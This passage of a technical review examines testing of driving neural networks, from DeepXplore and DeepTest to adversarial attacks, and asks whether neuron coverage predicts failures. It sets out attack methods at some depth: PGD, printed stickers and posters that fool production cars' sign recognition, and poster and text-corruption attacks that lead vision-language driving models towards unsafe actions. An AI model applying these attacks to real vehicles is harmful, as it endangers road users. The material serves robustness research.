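The coverage term's contribution is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran three experiments on handwritten digits with and without it. With the term, coverage rose by little more than one percentage point and disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. They considered this worthwhile because the images became more diverse, and finding a few different faults is more useful than finding a thousand variations on one. But they measured diversity as the average distance between the generated images and their seed, which shows how much the tool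 changed the images rather than whether the images exposed different faults.

DeepXplore cannot detect a mistake that all the networks it compares make. Pei and colleagues think such a mistake is unlikely in practice because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. However, the networks in their own driving experiment were only weakly independent, since they were three versions of one design trained on the same images. If those images contain no snow, all three networks may misread a snowy road in the same way. DeepXplore also takes longer to find disagreements between similar networks. For two digit networks whose training sets differed by 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average to find the first disagreement. The average rose to 616 steps when the sets differed by 100 images, and when they differed by one image, DeepXplore found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

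Pei and colleagues also used the answer most networks gave as the label when they retrained networks on the new images. This removes the need for human labelling, but if two of three networks give the same wrong answer, the third is trained to give it too.

### DeepTest: one network and a rule about steering

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, which lets developers test a single steering network without training two more. It checks whether the network satisfies a metamorphic relation, namely that it steers roughly the same way on the same road in different light or weather. They applied it to three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition.

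DeepTest changes images in nine ways. It adds a constant to every pixel to alter the brightness and multiplies every pixel by a constant to alter the contrast. It can also shift, scale, rotate, blur or shear (slant sideways) the image. It can add rain or fog too, effects that Tian and colleagues created by combining Adobe Photoshop filters.

The tool uses neuron coverage to choose which image transformations to combine. It applies two randomly chosen transformations to a seed image. If coverage rises, it keeps the new image as another seed and soon tries the same transformations again. It drops a seed after a set number of attempts on it fail to raise coverage. Starting from 100 images, this search raised coverage of Chauffeur's image-processing part from 46% to 88% with 254 new images. By comparison, applying seven transformations one at a time, at ten strengths each, produced 7,000 images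 and reached 75%.

Some of the gain in this comparison may come from combining transformations rather than from the guidance, because the guided search applied several to the same image, while the 7,000 images had one each. A random search over combined transformations would separate the two effects. The guided search also had little room to increase coverage in networks that were nearly covered from the start. In Rambo's largest part, the 100 original images already activated 13,008 of 13,473 neurons, and the guided search added 142. In Chauffeur's other part, which keeps a memory of earlier frames, almost the same neurons were active whichever single transformation the tool applied.

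### How much steering error to allow

Identical steering is too much to demand, so DeepTest allows an error in proportion to the network's usual one. If $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for the original image $i$ and $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the transformed image, the network passes when

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\, \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses $\lambda$, and the choice has an enormous effect on the number of failures that Tian and colleagues counted across the three networks.

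| $\lambda$ | Single transformations | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 5$, which gives the total of 6,339 erroneous behaviours. It helps to translate that setting into degrees. They scale angles so that 1 stands for the maximum of 25 degrees, and they measured a mean squared error of 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. If those errors are on the same scale, the largest error that passes at $\lambda = 5$ is

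$$25\sqrt{5 \times 0.05} = 12.5^\circ \text{ for Rambo}, \qquad 25\sqrt{5 \times 0.10} \approx 17.7^\circ \text{ for Epoch}.$$

Both are very generous for a car at speed. The formula also gives the less accurate network an easier test. At $\lambda = 10$, Epoch's allowance reaches the full 25 degrees, so the network could turn the wheels fully on a straight road and still pass. A fixed tolerance in degrees, tighter at high speed, would avoid this, although someone would have to justify the number.

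Another complication is that the relation compares the network's output on the transformed image with the human's steering, not with the network's output on the original image. This prevents a network from passing merely because it makes the same mistake on both images. But some failures may also have nothing to do with the transformation, since the network may have been just as wrong on the original.

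For some transformations the relation itself is doubtful. Shifting a road image sideways resembles moving the car within its lane, and a car that is off-centre should steer back. Bojarski and colleagues had trained DAVE-2 on shifted and rotated images too, but with the steering labels corrected so that the car would return to its proper position. DeepTest expects no such correction for small shifts. To limit false alarms, Tian and colleagues left out any setting of a single transformation that moved the network's average error by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$:

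$$|\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{trans}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}| \le \varepsilon.$$

The reasoning is that a large jump in average error probably means that the right answer has changed. It could also mean that the network fails on nearly every image transformed in that way, and then the filter throws out the worst failures and keeps the occasional ones. At $\lambda = 5$, the number of failures from single transformations rises from 95 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ to 641 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

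Tian and colleagues checked the 6,339 reported failures by eye and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was higher for single transformations, at 27 out of 330, or about 8%. One false alarm they show is an image shifted by 50 pixels in each direction. They describe their judgements as subjective. Because they checked only reported failures, they could not find any that the tolerance had hidden.

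### What DeepTest found

Although DeepTest is a coverage-guided tool, its guided search produced only 820 of the 6,339 failures. The rest came from fog, rain and single transformations that the testers applied without using coverage. The guided search appears much more effective per image. It generated 1,339 images for the three networks, and if these include the 820 failures, about six in ten made a network steer badly. But those images combined several changes and did not pass through the filter, so the comparison is again partly between heavy and light distortion.

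The networks also differed widely within these totals. Rambo had 4,112 failures in fog, nearly two thirds of the total, while Chauffeur had 201 and Epoch 135. In rain, however, Chauffeur had 650 failures and Rambo only 27. Rambo's 4,112 failures may well be one fault seen thousands of times, so an engineer would learn more from knowing that Rambo cannot cope with this fog than from the count.

Failures are most useful if they help to fix the network. Tian and colleagues added rain and fog to images from one Udacity recording, retrained Epoch with two thirds of them, and tested it on the rest. Epoch's mean squared error fell by nearly half, from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On the original images it fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. However, the held-out images came from the same recording and had the same artificial effects, so the experiment shows only that Epoch learned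 to handle rain added in Photoshop to images of that road. Real rain also puts drops on the lens and reflections on the asphalt, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their effects may not match it exactly. The networks also did not control braking or acceleration, so a car that steered correctly through thick fog without slowing down would pass all of these tests.

### Generated weather and faster fuzzers

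To improve on crude filters, DeepRoad, a 2018 tool, generates weather with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones, so that the first learns to make convincing pictures. DeepRoad turns an image of a clear road into a snowy or rainy one and compares the driving network's steering on the two versions. It also checks whether an input is close enough to the training data for the driving network to handle. TACTIC, which Guo and colleagues describe, goes further by searching generated weather conditions for those that both change the steering most and raise coverage.

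Generated weather looks more realistic than a filter, which leaves the lane markings in place, but a generator redraws the whole picture and might bend a kerb or erase a parked car. The original steering angle would then no longer be a valid test oracle. If the network swerved, a tester would have to check whether the generator had changed the scene.

Pursuing coverage can also make test images less realistic, since unusual images are an easy way to produce unusual activations. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), whose experiments included the Udacity data, found that raising neuron coverage made the inputs less natural. A common precaution is to discard any image that differs too much from its seed. DeepHunter, a fuzzer from 2019, limits both the number of pixels that may change and the size of each change. This keeps the oracle sound but prevents the tests from reaching scenes that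 differ much from the seeds.

DeepHunter also introduced a way of choosing seeds that favours those used less often but leaves every seed some chance of selection, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a few images. *Fuzzing the brain*, which applies a similar loop to networks that control electrical stimulation of the nervous system, instead favours seeds that have already led to safety violations. This finds more failures quickly, but they may closely resemble failures already found.

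TensorFuzz, also from 2019, changes the test for novelty in step 5. It records the activations of a whole layer as a point and keeps a new input if its point lies farther than a set distance from the nearest recorded one. The number of recorded points can keep growing after neuron coverage would have reached 100%, but, like NLC, it has no maximum to aim for. It remains unclear from either fuzzer whether coverage is the best guide. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a comparison in which DeepHunter was less effective than an attack that simply follows the gradient towards a wrong answer.

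### From neuron coverage to steering angle

To see whether neuron coverage is related to what the car does, Tian and colleagues compared each image's coverage with the network's steering angle. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Epoch, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo. Even the weaker correlations are statistically significant because there were so many images, but coverage and steering angle barely moved together in two of the three networks.

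In *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021), from Loyola University Maryland and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made new images with realistic transformations, ran them through a trained driving network, and examined the effect on neuron coverage and on the network's output. Measuring the output directly is sensible because a transformation can activate many new neurons without changing the steering, in which case it has revealed no fault. It can also reveal a serious fault, such as steering towards the kerb, without activating any new neurons. The steering angle is also easier to discuss with people who have to approve the car.

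Another group with NIST members chose transformations systematically instead of using coverage feedback. *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) applied combinatorial testing, which picks a small set of tests so that every combination of a few settings occurs at least once. Seven on-off transformations have 128 possible combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every on-off combination of every pair. The combined transformations exposed inconsistent steering in three Udacity networks and raised neuron coverage. *Evaluation of T Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2021) then compared the neuron coverage of this approach with that of DeepTest. The method that activates more neurons may not be the one that finds more steering errors, which this comparison did not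 measure.

One clear advantage of combinatorial testing over the coverage-guided loop is that testers can state in plain words what they covered, such as "every pair of fog, low light and camera tilt". An engineer can't tell which driving conditions were tested from a figure like "88% of neurons".

### Where the method stands

DeepXplore and DeepTest started a field in which Guo and colleagues found 89 papers published between October 2017 and April 2025. The number of papers per year dipped slightly in 2021, when doubts about the coverage criteria were growing, and rose again from 2022. Later tools replace the greedy search with evolutionary algorithms or tree search, and some make the changes with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. Guo and colleagues consider generative models promising but underexplored, especially for using coverage to guide image generation.

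Driving is a smaller part of this research than the papers' introductions tend to suggest. Of the 89 studies, 64 used the MNIST handwritten digits and nine used the Udacity driving data. Success on digits is weak evidence that a method will work on the road, because a digit is a single small image with one right answer, while a driving network may receive video, may remember earlier frames and has a range of acceptable outputs.

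Guo and colleagues name several open problems, including how coverage relates to the goals of testing, whether methods transfer to other tasks and models, obstacles to practical use, and the lack of standard evaluations and tools. Their tally of experiments illustrates the first and last of these. Thirty-six studies of test generation reported the number or proportion of generated inputs that revealed errors, but only nine measured how varied the errors were. Eight tested what difference the coverage guidance made. Only one, DeepTest, examined how the oracle's settings affected the results, and there a change in $\lambda$ reduced the number of failures found with single transformations from 23,391 to 3.

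## How adversarial inputs are found and what they do to a vehicle

DeepXplore changed images both to activate new neurons and to make one network disagree with the others. An attacker can ignore the neurons and search for wrong outputs alone. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ the right answer and $\delta$ the change to the image. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from $y$, such as the squared error in a steering angle. The attacker then looks for

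$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The condition on the right is the attacker's budget, which limits the change in any pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$. Without a budget, the search could turn a photograph of a stop sign into a photograph of a tree, and a network that then reported no stop sign would be correct. If the search finds a wrong output within the budget, the network is not locally robust at $x$.

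### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to run this search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, credit to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues. It starts from the original image and repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ guides the search, as it does in DeepXplore, but here the quantity to raise is the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the same step size $\alpha$, up or down, whichever makes the network more wrong. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8 shades and a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can climb to 108 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection puts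 it back to 108. (The word "descent" is a leftover from training, where the same kind of step lowers the loss.)

A simple case shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a network's output were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel moves one shade up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 1. If each pixel instead moves in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes add up and the sum moves by 100. A real network is more complicated, so the best direction changes as the pixels change, and PGD recalculates the gradient at every step.

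*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared PGD with a single-step version of it on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that turns images and text into driving actions. An attack succeeded if the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. On daytime images, PGD succeeded 95% of the time and the single-step version 79%.

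PGD requires the network's weights, which a car maker normally keeps secret. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient by sending the network many slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs, or can build the attack on a public network and try it on the secret one. Attacks transferred this way often fail. When Zeng and colleagues ran PGD directly on TransFuser, a driving network that combines camera and lidar data, it succeeded 85% to 92% of the time, but PGD images made for SimLingo succeeded on TransFuser only 8.4% of the time. Transfer worked better in the other direction, with images made for TransFuser succeeding on SimLingo 51% of the time.

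An adversarial input may exist even if PGD doesn't find one, because the search follows a single path of increasing loss and can get stuck at a local maximum. Only a proof that covers every permitted change to the input can rule one out.

### Surviving distance, angle and light

To change individual pixels, an attacker needs access to the camera's data. A physical adversarial input is instead an object in the scene, such as a sticker on a sign or a printed poster. The same sticker may cover a handful of pixels at 50 metres and thousands at 5 metres. The car sees it at a changing angle, and the printer, the sun and the camera all alter its colours. A pattern that works in a single photograph will probably not survive all this, so the attacker looks for one that works on average:

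$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[L\big(f(T(x,\delta)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $T$ places the pattern $\delta$ in the scene $x$ under randomly chosen viewing conditions. The budget now allows large colour changes, but only within the area of the sticker, which should not look suspicious to passers-by.

An attack with a high average success rate can still fail often at particular distances or in particular light. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to make posters that sign-recognition networks mistake for traffic signs. The posters resemble logos or street art. They succeeded in 83.3% of video frames across distances of up to 30 metres, several angles and three light levels. The success rate of the false STOP sign fell from 85.4%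 in sunshine to 47.8% at night, while that of the false 5 km/h speed limit stayed above 96% in all conditions. On one older recognition network, the false STOP sign succeeded in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres.

To check whether the posters would fool people too, Ma and colleagues surveyed 121 participants. About 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought the DiffSign image was likely to appear in daily life, which suggests that many people might notice something odd about it.

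### Attacks on production cars

Most tests of physical attacks have used academic networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the February 2025 NDSS security conference. All three are hiding attacks, which use stickers on a real sign to try to stop the car from recognising it. The four cars are among five recent models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. As agreed with the companies, Wang and colleagues do not reveal which four they tested or which car gave which result.

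Two of the cars recognise STOP signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), so there were five functions to attack. The researchers could not see inside the cars' networks, so they built each of the three attacks on two public ones, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. For each of the 30 combinations of function, attack and source network, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, before passing a STOP sign or on passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, the cars displayed every sign on every run.

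In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers never worked. In the other two they worked on all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6 out of 90, or 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks moved from one academic network to another.

Both successes were against the STOP function of a single car. The 100% figure applies only to those two combinations, and the average over all six for that function was 33.3%. Three runs are also very few. An attack that works 40% of the time would succeed in all three about one time in 16 and fail in all three about one time in five. Even so, a car that misses a STOP sign on three approaches out of three because of a printed sticker has a serious defect, and Wang and colleagues reported it to the manufacturer.

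The published success rates did not predict which attacks would work on cars. One of the two successful attacks had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%. The attack with the highest, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a production vehicle. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code. The rebuilding could explain some of the failures, but their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the academic networks.

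They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate includes all sales of the five brands. They tested one model each from four of the brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

### Why one glimpse of a sign can be enough

Some of the gap may come from the way the cars store signs. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking would have dropped the sign within about three seconds. These three cars evidently store a sign's type and position until they have passed that position.

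This design makes hiding a sign much harder. If the network recognises the sign even once on the approach, the car stores it, and any later success by the attacker comes too late. For a false sign the opposite holds, since a single mistaken recognition puts it in memory. Suppose the approach contains $m$ moments at which the car could store a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

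$$P(\text{hide}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign}) = 1-(1-p)^m.$$

An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment has a probability of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ of hiding it at all 20 moments. An attack that creates a false sign only 10% of the time at each moment has a probability of $1-0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$ of creating one at least once in 20 moments.

| Detection moments | Hiding a sign, 90% per moment | False sign, 10% per moment |
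|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

The number of moments depends on how quickly the car can store a sign. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, so 20 moments would require it to store a sign in about a tenth of a second. The parked-car experiment showed only that one second is enough, which would allow two moments. Treating the moments as independent is also a strong assumption, because the sticker and the light hardly change from one to the next. If all the moments succeeded or failed together, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of success at each moment would still work 90% of the time.

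Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to academic networks, measuring success separately in each 5-metre stretch of the approach. For hiding attacks built on one network and tried on six others, the average success rate fell from 39.1% of frames to an estimated 12.6% of approaches. Even with full access to the network, one attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, largely because it worked only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. One team's hiding attack was more effective than its false-sign attack when judged by frames, but including memory reversed the ranking, with the false-sign attack at 64.2% and the hiding attack at 12.4% when transferred to other networks.

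However, memory cannot explain all the results on the cars, because the car whose STOP function failed stores signs, and the one that doesn't store them resisted all six combinations. Wang and colleagues therefore call memory only a potential major factor. The commercial networks may also differ too much from the public ones for most of the attacks to transfer.

The low test speed may also have helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so the recognition network had roughly seven times as long to detect it. A hiding attack that failed on the car-park roof might work better at higher speeds.

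The results for false signs on production cars fit the arithmetic better. Ma and colleagues drove two cars from leading brands past DiffSign posters, ten times in each arrangement, and cleared the signs stored in the car between runs. The cars displayed a false speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

### From a wrong output to a wrong action

A vehicle may show a false sign on its dashboard without acting on it. Ma and colleagues tested whether false STOP signs affect driving by counting how often a simulated car stopped for them in CARLA, a driving simulator. The DiffSign attack made the car stop in all ten trials. An earlier attack never made it stop in ten trials, although it had fooled the network used to create it in 98.6% of 1,000 test images. The car recognised the earlier attack's sign only at close range, too late to affect its driving. A single recognition can put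 a false sign in a vehicle's memory, but it must happen early enough for the vehicle to respond.

The CARLA trial is a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's actions change what its sensors detect next. An open-loop test uses recorded scenes, so even after a bad steering command, the next image appears as if the car had driven correctly. Closed-loop tests can reveal small errors that build up and large errors that the car recovers from.

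Zeng and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of SimLingo on ten CARLA routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark. They altered one camera frame in every ten. Without an attack, the model completed every route with no infractions. The table gives averages over the ten routes for four attacks: PGD; the one-step version of PGD; NCF, which changes the colours in the image; and their own method, AFM, which uses an image generator to make the changes hard to see.

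| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions | Routes on which the car got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| One step | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |
| AFM | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Recolouring the image lowered route completion more than any other attack, but it caused no collisions because the car never moved. The car drove furthest under the one-step attack, which also caused the most collisions. A stationary car can be dangerous on a motorway, but a safety engineer would want to know which kind of failure an attack causes, and this cannot be determined from route completion alone. A frame-by-frame error rate is even less informative.

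Sahu and colleagues studied disturbances that resemble interference with the camera. They tested TransFuser and another driving network, InterFuser, on a single 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The disturbances were blur, which sound waves can cause by disrupting a camera's image stabiliser; coloured stripes, like those from electromagnetic interference; and small digital changes that create "ghost" objects. The researchers altered only the camera images, not the data from lidar or the other sensors.

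The tests used CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A collision with another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that completes the route but hits two vehicles scores 36. With blur in every frame, TransFuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and InterFuser's from 74 to 1.5. With blur in every eleventh frame, or about twice a second, TransFuser scored 36 and InterFuser 70.

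The results for the other disturbances are erratic. InterFuser scored a perfect 100 in three of its nine runs with coloured stripes, better than with clean images. It normally drives so cautiously that it ran out of time on the clean route, and the stripes may have made it less cautious. Because the experiment used only one route, a single collision can change the score a great deal. The results therefore support the claim that continuous blur is disastrous much better than they support any ranking of the milder attacks. Sahu and colleagues attribute InterFuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that restricts its actions.

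They also trained a small network to recognise the three disturbances, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. However, the training data contained the same three disturbances, and the attackers in the test did not try to evade the detector.

### Models that read and write

Some newer driving models describe the scene in words or explain a decision before acting. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA. In one scenario, an adversarial poster on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right into a concrete barrier on a highway.

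With the posters in place, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without them. The errors lasted 6 to 8 consecutive frames on average, with frames taken half a second apart, so requiring the same recommendation in three frames would not have filtered them out. Fernandez and colleagues describe the experiments as closed-loop, but they report recommendations rather than crashes and do not state how many trials they ran. They also prepared the posters for mild viewing conditions, with brightness varying by only 10%. The results show that the models recommend unsafe actions near these posters, but not how often a car with its own emergency braking would have hit anyone.

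LeapVAD's written descriptions did not reliably reveal the danger. They still mentioned the pedestrian or the crossing in 48.2% of the attacked frames, but LeapVAD recommended accelerating in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, LeapVAD recommended accelerating despite mentioning the pedestrian or the crossing in at least 16.6% of them.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked the text that a driving model receives and left the images unchanged. They tested Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two NVIDIA models that write brief reasoning before producing a trajectory. The attack scrambled words, changed capitals and introduced character errors in the instructions, while keeping the meaning recognisable. A faulty speech-to-text system could produce similar errors.

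The open-loop test used 195 recorded driving samples, with up to 100 corrupted versions of the text for each. For Alpamayo 1, at least one version substantially changed parts of the model's reasoning in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on the part. For Alpamayo 1.5, the range was 42% to 63%. Changing the trajectory was harder. The attack added more than a metre of average error in 33.6% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 11.5% for Alpamayo 1.5.

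The closed-loop test used 50 clips in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, and applied one random corruption at each step instead of searching for the worst. The attack changed the trajectory in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. It changed the reasoning in 48% to 62% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5. The trajectory rates are higher than in the open-loop test even though the attacker did less searching, probably in part because small deviations accumulate as the car drives. The two tests also define success differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

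An attack succeeds in the closed-loop test if, for several steps in a row, the car strays further from the reference path than it did with clean text. Neither test requires a crash for success. Attacks on Alpamayo 1 succeeded in 36 of 50 clips (72%) but added only about three or four collisions. Reading the 72% as a crash rate would therefore greatly overstate the physical harm in this experiment, although even three extra collisions in 50 short clips would be unacceptable on a road.

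The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their driving. Large changes in the reasoning often came with little change in trajectory, and sometimes the reverse happened. In the open-loop test, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1's reasoning were followed by slightly fewer predicted collisions, whereas successful attacks on its trajectory raised the collision rate by 5.8 percentage points, to 15.6%. An engineer who checked only the reasoning would miss some dangerous trajectories and flag some harmless ones.

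Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested a simple defence that cleaned up capitals, stray characters and misspelled words before the text reached the model. It reduced the rate of overall changes to Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. They did not test it against attackers who knew about the cleaning step and tried to get around it.

### Attacks on public roads

These attacks would require very different kinds of access in traffic. The poster attack requires only a printer and a place to hang the poster. The digital attacks on SimLingo require access to the car's camera feed, and AFM took 6.7 seconds to prepare one image, about 20 times too slow to alter every tenth frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second. The text attack requires control over the instructions the model receives.

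The experiments on production cars show that printed patterns can make some commercial systems miss a real sign or display a false one. But researchers staged all of those tests, and none of the six studies counts attacks by outsiders in public traffic, so they don't show whether such an attack has ever happened. Crash records might not show this either, because a car that misses a STOP sign because of a sticker may leave the same log entry as one that misses it because of glare. To tell the two apart, investigators might need the camera images or an inspection of the sign.

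## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Coverage-guided testing assumes that test suites with higher coverage expose more failures. The early evidence for this was thin. DeepGauge added adversarial images to standard test sets, found that most of its coverage scores rose, and took this as a sign that higher coverage could mean a better chance of finding defects. But even if adversarial images activate unusual neurons, images chosen for activating unusual neurons won't necessarily make the network fail.

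The enlarged test sets also contained more images, which raises both coverage and the number of failures. Suppose every image has a 1% chance of causing a failure, whichever neurons it activates. A set of 1,000 images will then cause about ten failures, compared with about one for a set of 100, and will usually have higher coverage too. Failures would therefore rise with coverage even though coverage had no effect on them. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tested more directly whether higher coverage finds more failures.

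### An attack that also raises coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, kept the size of the suites fixed. They built 2,095 suites of 100 images each and altered the images with one of two attacks. One was projected gradient descent (PGD). The other was the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which looks for the smallest change that makes the network wrong. Neither attack normally changes coverage much, so they added a term that does. For CW, the search becomes

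$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) + \|\delta\|_\infty + \lambda \sum_{l} D\big(a_l(x+\delta),\, U\big).$$

In this version $L$ is small when the network is wrong, and $c$ sets its weight. The last term measures how far the activations $a_l$ in each layer are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which all neurons are equally active. In a layer of four neurons, the divergence $D$ is 0 if all four are equally active and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if only one is active. Minimising the term spreads activity across the layer and tends to raise less active neurons above the coverage threshold.

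Four of the eight networks classified digits, two classified the small CIFAR-10 images, and two were steering networks of the DAVE-2 design. Harel-Canada and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the target layers and the attack settings to produce test suites with different coverage. They then correlated neuron coverage with the share of images the network got wrong. They did this for each combination of the eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds, which gave 64 correlations.

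Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, defined in the study as 0.7 or more. Of the rest, 21 were positive but weaker, 33 were negative, and 8 had no value. Both strong correlations came from one digit-recognition network under the CW attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Under PGD, the same network's correlations at those thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to build an effective test suite. The 33 negative correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because only one was strong and some were as small as −0.04. Averaged over the networks, the correlation lay between −0.38 and 0.10, depending on the attack and threshold. These results better support the milder conclusion that a suite's neuron coverage barely helps to predict how many failures it contains.

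They also report that the attacks succeeded less often as the coverage term gained weight. The average success rate was 65% without the term, 53% at $\lambda = 1$ and 35% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$. This drop may not be specific to coverage, because a search with two objectives will usually do worse at each. The experiment had no control with an unrelated second objective, such as making the images greener, which might also have weakened the attack. Whatever the cause, the lower success rate matters to a tester with a limited budget, but it is not inevitable, since about 23% of the suites had a success rate of 100%.

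### The two steering networks

The results for the steering networks are similar to those for the other networks. The table gives the correlation between neuron coverage and failures at each threshold. The variant of DAVE-2 has no values under CW.

| Network and attack | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, CW | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| DAVE-2, PGD | 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.34 |
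| DAVE-2 variant, PGD | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the steering range from −25 to 25 degrees into 25 intervals of two degrees and counted an angle in the wrong interval as a failure. This is a crude test oracle. A move from 0.9 to 1.1 degrees counts as a failure, while a larger move from −0.9 to 0.9 degrees doesn't. An error of 40 degrees counts the same as one that barely crosses a boundary.

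The coverage term also failed to raise coverage on DAVE-2 at the higher thresholds. Relative to the original images, it lowered average coverage by about 6% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 16% at 0.75. The correlations use the coverage that each suite actually reached, so this problem does not invalidate them.

### Natural images and balanced answers

A test suite needs more than a high failure count, so Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked whether the altered images still looked natural. They used two automatic scores that rely on a network trained on photographs. The Inception Score is higher when each image clearly belongs to one category and the set contains many categories. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how much the altered images differ from the originals. Because both scores suit photographs, the researchers left out the digit-reading networks. Of the 64 correlations, 1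 supported a strong positive link between coverage and naturalness, and 44 were negative.

This result is more lopsided than the one for failures, and it fits how the search works, since activating inactive neurons often takes a larger change to the image. However, the Inception Score is an odd measure for driving images because it is higher when images span more categories, and every image in the Udacity set shows a road.

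The remaining criterion was balance, meaning whether the network's answers on a suite cover all the classes evenly. If $p_i$ is the share of images that the network assigns to class $i$, and there are $S$ classes, the evenness is

$$J = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S}.$$

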